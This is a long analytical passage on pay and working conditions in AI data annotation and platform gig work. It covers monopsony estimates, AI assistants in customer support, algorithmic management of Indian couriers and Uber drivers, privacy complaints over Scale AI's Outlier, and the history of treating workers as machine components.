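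The estimate also applies to quick decisions about tiny tasks. The appendix to *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* assumes that workers are short-sighted and finish jobs instantly. That is reasonable for a three-cent review, but someone choosing where to annotate for the next three months has more reason to compare buyers and avoid those who have paid badly. The elasticity for steady work is therefore probably higher than 0.1.

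Estimates for ordinary jobs are much higher. One US study based on applications through the job site CareerBuilder put *e* at about 5.8 for a single firm, which would mean workers get 85% of the value they add. But estimates depend heavily on the method. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) reports a median of around 14 from studies that infer *e* from how wages vary with a firm's employment, far above the results of other methods. It also reports that publication bias, where some results are more easily published than others, is widespread in this research.

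The closest comparison for skilled online work is PeoplePerHour, a UK-based freelance platform. In *Market power and artificial intelligence work on online labour markets*, Duch-Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues (2022) examined 428,484 projects posted there between 2014 and 2016 and found elasticities of 0.06 to 0.15, close to those on Mechanical Turk. This is surprising, because freelancers on PeoplePerHour can bargain. But the study measured how the number of bids changed with a project's budget, not what the bidders asked for. Projects received about eight bids on average and usually needed only one freelancer, so the number of bids is weak evidence of how far a buyer can push down the final price.

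All these estimates use data from before the boom in chatbot training. A search found no 2025 or 2026 estimate of the elasticity facing companies that buy annotation.

### Pressure on outsourcing firms

Some annotators work for outsourcing firms instead of choosing between three-cent tasks, and these firms often depend on a few large buyers. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, Margarida Silva finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 data-work suppliers, and that one client can provide 14% to 48% of a supplier's revenue. The supplier TELUS lists the loss of major contracts as a business risk and says clients may push for lower prices.

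The formula applies separately to each company in such a chain. If a developer pays an outsourcing firm $6 for an hour of labelling, the firm cannot pay the annotator more than $6 for long, even if the data is worth $20 to the developer. A firm with a thin profit margin might be paying its staff almost all it can while most of the value goes to its client. The $6 may also be low because hundreds of suppliers compete for the contract.

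Appen's work for Google shows how insecure a raise can be. US workers training the model now called Gemini won an increase from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and organising. A year later, in 2024, Google said it was ending the contract, which had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing is consistent with Google leaving because of the raise but doesn't prove it, and Google may have had other reasons to consolidate.

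### Worldwide competition for tasks

Pay can be low even if no buyer has power over it, because people in Manchester, Cairo and Manila can all label the same photograph, and the buyer only needs enough people who will accept its price. Fairwork (2025), which rated 16 platforms for remote work, notes that most buyers are in rich countries and most available workers are in poorer ones. It cites a World Bank estimate of between 154 million and 435 million online workers, a range so wide that it is hard to say how crowded the market is. An Australian woman on Fiverr said her main problem was "high competition driving down rates". Alejandra, who annotated for Appen in Peru, aimed to make $10 to $15 in a day of six to nine hours but sometimes made only $1 or $3 because other people took the tasks before she could open them.

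People accept lower pay where other jobs are scarce. GIZ lists high youth unemployment and weak regulation among the conditions that have brought data work to poorer countries. In the Egyptian survey, platform pay was only about 20 cents an hour above the $1.01 average for work in Egypt. That is what one would expect if buyers offered just enough to attract Egyptian workers, regardless of what the labels were worth to the buyers. But most respondents have degrees, so the other jobs open to them may pay more than the average.

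International competition lowers pay for British annotators but can raise it for Egyptian ones. *The Condition of the Turking Class* (Horton, 2010) made this case early, comparing access to foreign buyers with the large gains people make by migrating to richer countries. Horton also thought good policy would have to weigh those gains against the poor treatment that critics described.

But buyers on Mechanical Turk can restrict tasks by country, and Amanda, a Brazilian worker, told Fairwork that most jobs there were closed to people from Brazil. One Egyptian worker claimed that a task paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas, though the two tasks may have differed. If buyers set pay by country, they can pay workers in each country little more than their other options would, and workers in one country cannot undercut those in another.

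Worldwide competition between workers and monopsony are easy to confuse because both lead to low pay. If buyers competed enough, one that paid less than the going rate would lose most of its workers to others. The Mechanical Turk results show the opposite, at least for small tasks. Competition between workers still affects what people will accept and how much an extra label is worth.

### Piece rates, rejected work and hidden prices

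Most platforms pay by the task, so workers' hourly pay falls when a task takes longer than the buyer expected. If a buyer offers 50 cents for a task it expects to take six minutes, the worker earns $5 an hour at that speed but only $3.33 if the task takes nine minutes. *Forced volatility* (2026) found that the earnings of Indian couriers who deliver groceries within minutes rose steadily with the distance of each order but only loosely with the time it took. That time excluded waiting between orders, so the couriers' actual hourly pay was lower than the order times alone would suggest.

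Platforms can put some of this risk on buyers. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, makes buyers estimate how long a task takes and base the minimum payment on an hourly rate, while Mechanical Turk and Toloka let buyers set any price per task. Remotasks, part of Scale AI, now pays workers for time spent loading and reviewing tasks before annotation starts.

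Buyers can also refuse to pay. In Fairwork's 2025 survey of 776 workers in 100 countries, not all of them annotators, 31.2% had gone unpaid for some work and 38% had received a payment late. If buyers rejected one paid task in twenty, the worker in the earlier example would lose another $4.30 a week before costs, and her effective hourly pay would fall to about $3.05. Rejections can also reduce future earnings, because buyers on Mechanical Turk can exclude workers whose acceptance rate is too low. A worker with several rejections has fewer buyers to work for, which gives the remaining ones more power over her pay.

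Workers also struggle to find out which buyers pay well. Dube and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers can't sort tasks by real hourly pay, because tasks differ in how long they take, how enjoyable they are and how reliably the buyer approves payment. Workers have built sites such as Turkopticon to share information about buyers. Better information should weaken buyers' power if that power comes mainly from workers' ignorance, but the one test of this on PeoplePerHour points the other way. Bids became less sensitive to pay after the platform made buyers state the experience level they wanted, as a signal of what they would pay. This is only modest evidence against ignorance as the main source of buyers' power, because other things may have changed at the same time.

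Workers also lose track of their pay. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (Adamo and Cantarella, 2026) compared how 1,632 British Prolific workers responded to pay in an emoji-counting experiment and in a normal week. In the experiment, which showed pay on the screen, people adjusted their effort when pay changed. In their ordinary work they reacted much less to unexpected changes, and the difference came from people who didn't remember their earnings accurately. The study measured how much each person works, not how many workers a buyer would lose, so it isn't a new estimate of monopsony. But a buyer who cuts pay without anyone noticing has little reason to reverse the cut. Platforms can make pay changes harder to notice. After Appen moved to a new system in 2024, Alejandra could no longer see reports of her earnings.

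### Is low pay the price of flexibility?

A more benign explanation, based on the theory of compensating differentials, is that workers may choose to accept less money for a job with other advantages, such as working from home at hours they choose. Platform companies also make this argument. According to TIME's *Gig Workers Behind AI Face ‘Unfair Working Conditions,’ Oxford Report Finds* (2023), Amazon, Upwork and Fiverr disputed that minimum wages should apply to flexible, voluntary work. Amazon said that most people on Mechanical Turk treat it as part-time work and enjoy choosing their tasks.

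If flexibility explained most of the pay gap, we would expect annotators to have turned down better-paid work. Some do have alternatives. In the survey that Oxford Economics (2025) ran for Scale AI, 94% of US annotators had other professional or academic activities. But 83% of the Egyptian workers gave financial necessity as their main reason for doing the work. People who need money may also value flexible hours, but their need suggests that they had few better offers.

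The theory also predicts that if many buyers offer equally flexible work, those who pay less will lose workers. The low elasticities on Mechanical Turk count against this. Preferences may still matter, though, since in Dube and colleagues' model buyers have power over pay partly because workers like different tasks. Someone who enjoys judging reviews may keep doing it after a pay cut. Flexibility can therefore be both a benefit to workers and a reason buyers can underpay them.

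Survey evidence also makes me doubt that most online workers are happily trading pay for freedom. *In Crowd Veritas* asked workers what hourly pay they would accept for studies that run over a longer period. The averages were about $13 on Mechanical Turk, $10.50 on Prolific and $8.50 on Toloka, or four to six times the $2.15 that Fairwork's respondents earned. The samples differ, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would accept in practice, but the gap is very large.

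On PeoplePerHour, projects with a fixed total price attracted about a third fewer bids than hourly ones, even though a fixed price gives freelancers more freedom over their hours. Freelancers may dislike the risk that a project will overrun. Duch-Brown and colleagues contrast the bidding pattern with research on Uber drivers, who were willing to give up some pay for flexible hours. So flexibility probably explains some of the low pay of platform workers who have other jobs, but much less of the low pay of those who depend on platforms.

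### Why scarce experts earn more

The same formula explains why some annotators earn $100 an hour or more. If a lawyer's critiques add $200 an hour to an AI developer's revenue and *e* is 4, she earns $160 an hour. If *e* were 0.1, she would earn only about $18, so her pay depends on her ability to leave as well as the value of her work. She can leave because few people can do her job, several companies want to hire those who can, and many of them have a profession that pays well.

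The PeoplePerHour data fit this explanation. The elasticity was higher for expert projects, so buyers who underpaid experts lost more of them. AI-related projects drew between 1.6% and 6.8% fewer bids than other projects and paid about 3% more. That premium is small, but the data stop in 2016, long before developers started paying doctors and lawyers to grade chatbots.

Experts' bargaining position depends on having other work. A lawyer with a busy practice can turn down a poor offer, but one who has just lost her job may have to take it. Some of Mercor's contractors had to do so when Musen ended and similar work came back at lower pay. If AI displaces many professionals, more of them will look for expert annotation work and fewer will have better options. Expert rates could then fall towards those of general annotators, even if the work is still worth as much to developers.

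## How AI tools and algorithmic management change low-paid jobs

AI also changes low-paid jobs that it does not eliminate. Some workers get an AI assistant, while others come under algorithmic management, in which software assigns, times, scores, pays, disciplines or dismisses them. Assistants have so far mostly helped the low-paid workers who have them. Algorithmic management has a worse record, especially in gig work.

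### An AI assistant for customer support

The most detailed evidence on AI assistants comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, monitored each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore.

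The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the three-hour training session that every agent needed, so members of the same team got access at different times. The researchers compared how each agent's results changed after getting access with how results changed among agents who did not yet have it. Managers chose who went first, which could exaggerate the benefit if they favoured their strongest agents. But the estimated effect was larger when the researchers used the date each team first got access instead of each agent's own date.

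Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled and experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. Some of the improvement came from learning, since agents who had used the assistant still did better during outages than before they got it.

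Customers also became more pleasant. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 to 1, and the average rose by 0.18, a large change for this data. The share of chats where the customer asked for a manager fell by nearly a quarter, from about 6%. This matters for job quality because angry customers are a common cause of burnout in contact centres, where by one estimate 60% of agents leave every year.

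Among agents with less than six months' experience, the rate of leaving fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. This result is less certain than the productivity gain because a person leaves a job only once, so the researchers could not compare the same agent before and after getting the AI assistant. The company may also have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

### Whether the work got easier

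Chats were 8.5% shorter when agents used the AI assistant. That would let an agent who dealt with one chat at a time fit in about 9% more, but agents handled about 15% more. The rest of the increase must have come from handling more chats at once or spending less time between them, so part of the productivity gain probably came from more intense work. The lower turnover suggests that new agents didn't find the job worse overall.

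A later trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba has a stronger design because the company assigned the assistant at random. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 support agents with less than a year's experience. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it.

Giving Alibaba's agents access to AI suggestions cut the time they took to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose slightly, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem. The effects look small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using one in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%. That is about half the gain at the software company, perhaps because Alibaba's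 chats followed standard procedures and lasted about 8 minutes on average, compared with about 40 at the software company.

Agents also replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote less. Weaker agents gained the most. The top fifth got worse ratings and more repeat contacts when they used the assistant, apparently because it interrupted their switching between simultaneous chats. This suggests that requiring all agents to follow its suggestions would be a mistake. The trial measured customers' reactions but not agents' stress or pay, so it doesn't show whether the job became more pleasant.

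Both studies suggest that assistants make support work easier for beginners, but it is less clear that beginners will keep the benefit. At the software company, managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and agents earned them by hitting targets such as chats per hour. They thought some agents had earned more since the company introduced the assistant, but warned that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people hit them.

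Suppose an agent earns $400 a month, plus $100 if she resolves at least 2.2 problems an hour. The AI assistant raises her rate from 2.0 to 2.3, so she gets the bonus. If the company then raises the target to 2.5, her pay falls back to $400, even though she resolves 15% more problems an hour than she did without the assistant.

The company could also have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. The study has no data on pay or total hiring, so it can't show whether the company cut staff. The best agents have a separate grievance, because their chats supplied many of the examples that trained the assistant, but it mostly made other people more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward people for helping to train a model.

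### How common algorithmic management is

Algorithmic management first drew attention in gig work but is now common in conventional firms. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries for the OECD, asking mid-level managers about 15 kinds of software. Some direct workers, for example by drawing up schedules. Others monitor workers, for example by tracking their speed or location, or evaluate them by setting targets and ranking them.

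In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include a lot of ordinary software, since a scheduling program counts even if it uses no AI. But more than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, so most of their firms used much more than scheduling software. Averaged over all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance.

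The main argument for algorithmic management is that software applies the same rule to everyone, whereas a supervisor may have favourites or prejudices. According to the OECD, 60% of managers say the tools improve their decisions. US managers commonly believe the software reduces bias, while those in Europe and Japan are more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are opinions, and managers may not notice bias in either software or supervisors. A proper test would compare how the two treat similar workers.

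Nearly two-thirds of managers who use the tools reported at least one problem. The most common were unclear responsibility for wrong decisions (28%), difficulty following the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%).

Managers also reported being more satisfied with their own jobs. But TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that the worker surveys cited in the OECD's report show lower job satisfaction, heavier workloads and more stress. TUAC has an interest in that finding, but it is plausible that the same tool can save a manager time and make the job worse for the workers under them.

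### A delivery shift, step by step

In gig work, software often does nearly everything a supervisor would do. Two Indian studies examine this closely. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 drivers, couriers and home-service workers, along with 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. One of the two had previously worked at an Indian platform. *Forced volatility*, a collaboration with a union of app workers in Delhi, uses pay records from riders for the grocery app Blinkit, but covers only 41 orders and 23 weekly records. The two studies help show how the system works and where it fails, but not how often it fails.

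Easy entry is one of the strongest points in the platforms' favour. Ravi, a hypothetical rider who delivers groceries in Delhi, needed a smartphone, a motorbike and some official documents to join, and could start earning within hours of applying. He didn't need a foreman who liked him or knew his family. One electrician told Kumar and Narayanan that he had been unemployed and had failed to find customers by handing out business cards, but that platform work now supports his family and has paid off his debt. Many other workers said that gig work was one of the few options they had.

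Ravi logs in and waits for an order, without knowing how the software chooses between him and the other riders nearby. He can't plan when to work either, because Blinkit and its competitor Instamart don't publish pay rates or bonuses for the coming days. Workers complain that newcomers get more orders and better pay, and that orders slow down just as a rider gets close to a bonus. The second complaint is hard to assess without the platforms' records, because people notice a quiet spell most when a bonus depends on the next order. Ravi can turn down an order, but the platform scores him partly on his acceptance rate.

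The app records when Ravi starts, where he goes and when he arrives. Some platforms count a trip as late if it starts five minutes behind schedule, whatever the traffic. In Delhi, gated housing estates lock some of their entrances at night, so riders have to take long, unpaid detours. Ravi can see the app's timing but can't get it adjusted. Workers say the app's chat support is good at helping them cancel an order or reach a customer.

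The courier's score combines customer ratings, complaints, acceptance rate, and how regularly he logs in and out. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) describes how platforms hold a lot of data about couriers but don't show them the wider context. A courier who waits for a slow restaurant may therefore have to deal with the customer's annoyance without knowing what caused the delay.

The platforms also ask riders for selfies, to check that the right person is working and is in uniform. One worker got a penalty for not wearing the company T-shirt, even though his photo showed him wearing it. Another said a friend sometimes worked under his name and the check hadn't caught it. Consistent rules don't help workers much if the software applies them wrongly, and a supervisor who could see the T-shirt would not have given the first worker a penalty.

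Orders in the Delhi sample paid about 48 rupees ($0.53) on average, for 5 kilometres and 20 minutes on the road. Blinkit has no minimum base rate per kilometre, and its rates change several times a day. Bonuses made up about a quarter of riders' weekly earnings. The study found that bonuses were smaller when earnings per order were higher, and concludes that platforms use bonuses to control when and how much people work. That is plausible, but the data are too limited to show it. Bonuses depend partly on how many orders a rider completes, so someone doing many short, low-paying orders would earn more in bonuses anyway.

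Of the three apps the researchers compared, one shows six months of past earnings, one shows a month and one shows two weeks. None breaks earnings down by order. A rider who suspects a pay cut may not have the records to prove it. The researchers built a chatbot to help riders collect screenshots of their pay, but few kept sending them, partly because many riders soon left or changed shifts.

Striking can work better than complaining. During Kumar and Narayanan's fieldwork, riders in Delhi switched off their accounts to protest lower payouts, and the company raised the payouts. But in *Forced volatility*, riders say that managers sometimes raise pay for a few days after a strike and then cut it below the old level.

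A platform can deactivate Ravi's account, which ends his income just as dismissal would. Some systems do this automatically after a set number of infractions, with no clear way to appeal. A driver on one platform said it deactivates people when a customer complains about an accident, even if someone else caused the accident. An interviewee said that some platforms had closed accounts after workers took part in protests.

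Being able to contest a decision matters most when a worker is deactivated, but workers say support is worst in deactivations and pay disputes. One recalled a chatbot that "does not listen to or understand our issues". The workers mostly wanted to talk to a person and get an answer by a fixed time. Most believed that people made the decisions, and one blamed "a team in Bangalore". They were partly right, since people write the rules and managers sometimes override pay rates during rain or strikes.

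In the small warehouses that supply riders like Ravi, handheld scanners, cameras and better layouts help staff pick goods faster. Automation can also spare workers some of the harshest conditions. But Kumar and Narayanan heard that rigid targets don't account for heat or flooding, and that workers risk penalties for delays they can't control. One store executive said he would rather not replace his staff with robots, partly because machines can't be pushed to work faster. Pushing people to work faster could injure them, but interviews can't show whether pace targets do. Testing that would require injury records, adjusted for hours worked, from warehouses before and after the targets were introduced.

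### Ride-hailing pay after algorithmic pricing

The data are much better on how pay changes when a platform changes its algorithm. Until 2023, Uber's UK fares depended on distance and time. Uber kept a fixed share, 20% and later 25%, and the driver got the rest. It then introduced "dynamic pricing", in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

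Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got around this with data protection law, which lets people request the records a company holds on them. With the help of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, 258 drivers shared their records of more than 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024.

They calculated hourly pay in two ways, both adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance:

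| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only time driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| All time logged in and available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The gap between the two falls in hourly pay shows that most of the loss came from more time spent waiting. Dividing pay per logged-in hour by pay per hour on jobs implies that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so it can recruit more drivers to shorten passengers' waits at little cost. The drivers in the study blamed an influx of new drivers. If they were right, Uber's freedom to add drivers without paying them to wait did more harm than the pricing software.

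The software changed how Uber and its drivers share each fare. Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, which supports the company's claim that its cut had not changed. But the median cut rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. The average did not reflect this change because Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips and lost money on some others. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. Some of that rise may reflect inflation and the recovery from the pandemic.

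Of 114 drivers with records covering the year before the change and the year after, 93 earned less per hour after it and 21 earned more. Those who earned more tended to accept a larger share of the trips they were offered, which fits drivers' suspicion that refusing trips leads to less work, though the difference was small. Drivers who joined after the change also earned more than established ones. That matches what Indian riders say about newcomers, but the newcomers may simply have worked at busier times.

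Earnings also became harder to predict, at least for a while. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips to predict pay in the next. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Experienced drivers' sense of which trips were worth taking therefore suddenly lost much of its value, but they could rebuild it if Uber kept the new system stable.

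The drivers were volunteers, some probably because they were already unhappy with Uber, so they may not represent the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. Binns and colleagues also say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from other changes at the time, such as in passenger demand. The change in how Uber divides each fare is much more certain, because it follows directly from the pricing system.

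### Monitoring on Outlier

Annotators work under similar software, and there is now a legal dispute over how much of it European law allows. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its annotation platform Outlier, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb alleges that the company collects huge amounts of personal data and makes workers go through invasive biometric checks before they can earn money. The group says more than 900,000 people work on Outlier.

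According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow workers and that keystrokes and mouse movements are recorded every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group that worked with noyb, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Workers also have to send identity documents and video of their faces to an outside company, Persona, and the complaints say that Outlier repeats these checks without explanation. Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) adds the allegation that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked.

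Scale AI rejected the claims the next day. It says it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026). A week after the filing, regulators had not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026).

Some monitoring may be justified. A source told Eastern Eye that the software tracks activity and takes screenshots to make sure people are paid correctly, and a platform that pays for time does need some way to measure it. Identity checks can stop people from selling access to their accounts. Neither purpose requires telling an advertising network that someone is at work. Consent is also a weaker defence here than on an ordinary website, because a worker who refuses loses the income. Regulators will have to decide whether that makes the consent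 invalid.

The allegation that Scale AI left requests for personal data unanswered is the least dramatic, but it may matter most to workers' pay. Binns and colleagues could show how Uber's cut of fares had changed only because drivers obtained their records. Annotators who can't get their own records have no way to check how Outlier assigns tasks or why it closed an account.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Indian worker who spent about 15 hours over three days comparing chatbot answers and expected to earn $20 to $30. Outlier suspended the account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. This is one person's account, and the worker may have broken a rule, but without an explanation neither the worker nor outsiders can tell.

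### Designs that improve jobs and designs that worsen them

The AI support assistants helped most where they taught beginners and left decisions to the agent. They would make the job worse if companies forced experienced agents to follow their suggestions, or raised targets so that agents used the time saved to do more work for the same pay. Strict automatic control can also be good for workers. Some Indian ride-hailing platforms log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent exhaustion, which a supervisor under pressure to fill orders might not do.

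The most harmful designs make workers lose income to things they don't control, such as waiting, traffic or a faulty photo check. Platforms could fix much of this with data they already have. If an app records a rider's detour around a locked gate, the platform could pay for it. Platforms could also show drivers the passenger's fare, keep a full history of earnings and send every deactivation to a person with the power to reverse it. Paying for waiting time would cost platforms more, but it would give them a reason not to sign up more riders than they need.

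Explaining the rules seems to help as well. In *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 gig workers and found that supportive management went with greater wellbeing. The link between supportive management and performance was weakest where workers found the software's supervision hard to interpret, and stronger where it was transparent. A survey can't show that transparency caused the difference, since transparent platforms may also be better run in other ways. But one of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees said that workers wouldn't understand the maths even if a company explained it. A clear statement of what tomorrow's orders will pay would probably be more useful to him.

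Workers can also help to design the system. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment for the OECD in which workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve jobs. The experiment was small, and agreeing on a design is easier than running a business with it. TUAC cites evidence from the Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have real influence over company decisions.

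In the OECD's survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about these tools, but TUAC notes that the firms mainly consulted managers. The Uber drivers in Binns and colleagues' study had formally accepted dynamic pricing, but one said they had agreed to it, as to many other things, "because we do not have any other option".

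## Whether workers are treated as parts of a machine

One complaint about annotation and gig work is that companies buy work in small pieces like any other supply, describe the people who do it in the language of software, and manage them as components that can be swapped at any time. *"AI Is African Intelligence"* (Koebler, 2026) describes a gathering of data labellers in Nairobi where one speaker told the audience, "We are just products, part of their operation". This complaint is separate from low pay, because a company could pay an annotator $100 an hour and still treat her as a component.

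### From the factory to Mechanical Turk

The charge that workers are treated as parts of a machine is older than computers. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Taylor argued that managers should take over the planning that skilled workmen did in their heads, break each job into timed steps and give every man written instructions. His best-known example is a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded iron at a steelworks, lifting and resting when a man with a watch told him to. By Taylor's account, Schmidt's output nearly quadrupled, from 12.5 to 47.5 tons a day, while his daily pay rose by about 60%, from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians have since shown that Taylor embellished the story.

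Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer who had trained as a coppersmith, criticised Taylor's programme in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that separating planning from doing takes away the knowledge that gives workers bargaining power, and lets employers hire lower-paid workers for the simple tasks that remain. Critics replied that he underrated workers' resistance and that many jobs became more skilled over the century.

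General annotation fits Braverman's description well, since engineers decide what counts as a pedestrian and annotators draw the boxes. Expert annotation fits it less well. A lawyer who writes down what makes a good legal memo does the planning herself, but she also gives her knowledge to the company, which was the first step in Taylor's method.

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to have people find duplicate product pages, which its software could not do reliably. It named the service after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside, and advertised it as "artificial artificial intelligence". In *What's Fair?*, M. Six Silberman explains the slogan as humans simulating an intelligent computer. When Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos presented the service in 2006, he called it "human-as-a-service", after "software as a service", the industry's term for renting software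 over the internet.

Lilly Irani (2015), in *The cultural work of microwork*, argues that this language does more than sell the product. Engineers like to think of their workplaces as creative and free of hierarchy, and a colleague doing dull work spoils that picture. One blogger wrote that he felt bad about asking a respected member of his support staff to sort emails by hand after a program broke. The office nicknamed the man the "Human API", after the interface that lets one program call on another. Mechanical Turk lets managers send such work to strangers they never see.

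Irani also found that start-ups supplying workers have a financial motive to present them as technology, because investors value software companies more highly than labour companies. An investor on one conference panel said he had hoped he was buying into a technology company, not a labour one. Irani and Silberman run a website for Mechanical Turk workers, so they are not neutral, but the slogans and the investor's remark don't depend on their sympathies.

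Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, call such labour "ghost work" in their 2019 book of that name. They argue that automation keeps creating new tasks that software can't yet do, and that platforms hide the people who do them. But they found workers helping each other outside the platforms by sharing tips and passing on good tasks. So workers may appear in the interface as isolated components even though they cooperate.

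### How an annotation interface does it

Irani's account of Mechanical Turk makes it possible to follow an invented task through the system:

1. A buyer's program posts 10,000 online comments and offers five cents for each judgement of whether a comment is offensive. It admits only workers from chosen countries with a high enough acceptance rate, and nobody else sees the task.
2. Three workers judge each comment. The buyer gets a spreadsheet with the answers, the time each took, and a string of letters and numbers in place of each worker's name.
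3. A program keeps the majority answer as the "ground truth" and marks the outvoted worker as wrong.
4. The buyer decides whom to pay. Amazon lets buyers refuse without giving a reason, and each refusal lowers the worker's acceptance rate.
5. A worker who objects can write to the buyer, who has little reason to reply.

Dahn Tamir, who bought work on a large scale, told Irani, "You cannot spend time exchanging email." If an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, reading a complaint about a five-cent task for one minute costs a dollar, twenty times the price of the task, so a buyer with no ill will might still ignore workers.

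Majority voting works well when mistakes are random. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 97% of the time. It works badly when the question has no clear answer. If 60% of careful readers find a sarcastic comment offensive and 40% find it harmless, three workers will split two to one 72% of the time, so 24% of all answers will be marked wrong although nobody made a mistake.

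*Data Annotation as Measurement*, published in August 2026, is largely about this problem. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five reasons a label can look wrong: the worker didn't follow the instructions, the instructions were ambiguous, the data didn't contain the answer, the question depended on personal values, or the wrong kind of annotator answered it. Only the first is the worker's error, and retraining or removing workers doesn't fix unclear instructions. But Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting large numbers of annotators and declining to pay them.

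They also cite earlier research finding that managers often see annotators as adversaries who will try to get paid for careless work. Their own interviewees mostly attributed errors to tiredness or to shortcuts such as judging a text by its keywords. All ten had done annotation and held research jobs in North America, so they may be more sympathetic than commercial buyers. The managers' suspicion has some basis, since people paid by the task gain by rushing, and two interviewees had trouble stopping workers from using chatbots to produce answers.

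### People standing in for software

Sometimes a person does the machine's job while the customer believes a machine is doing it, or can't tell. Irani describes how the robotics company Willow Garage used Mechanical Turk workers to help its "autonomous" robots with housework. The researchers were open about this and said people could help until software could recognise everyday objects.

In *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025), Michael Geoffrey Asia describes how he trained in air cargo in Nairobi, couldn't find work in aviation, and became a labeller at Sama. The pay didn't cover his needs, so he took a second job as a "text chat operator" at New Media Services. The advertisement promised "interactive and creative communication", but the job was to hold intimate conversations with lonely people under false names, usually with three to five personas open at once. He earned five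 cents a message, or $2 an hour if he sent one every 90 seconds.

Several operators ran the same persona on different shifts, and each had to read the earlier messages and continue the conversation without the customer noticing the change. A code showed which operator had sent each message. Asia could not refuse or skip a conversation, and a non-disclosure agreement kept him from telling his wife what he did. The company also occasionally tested operators to make sure they weren't bots. During one test he found himself defending the persona by insisting that he was a real woman, although he only had to prove that he was human.

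Customers sometimes asked Asia whether he was real. He came to suspect that some of them thought they were talking to an AI companion, and that the company was using his messages to train one. The company never confirmed either suspicion. Koebler's article describes him as the human labour behind AI sex bots, which is more than his testimony establishes. Asia now helps to lead the Data Labelers Association and writes as a campaigner, but he describes the job from his own experience. His account is enough to show that operators worked as interchangeable parts of one fictional person, whether customers took that person for a human or a program.

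### Four possible wrongs

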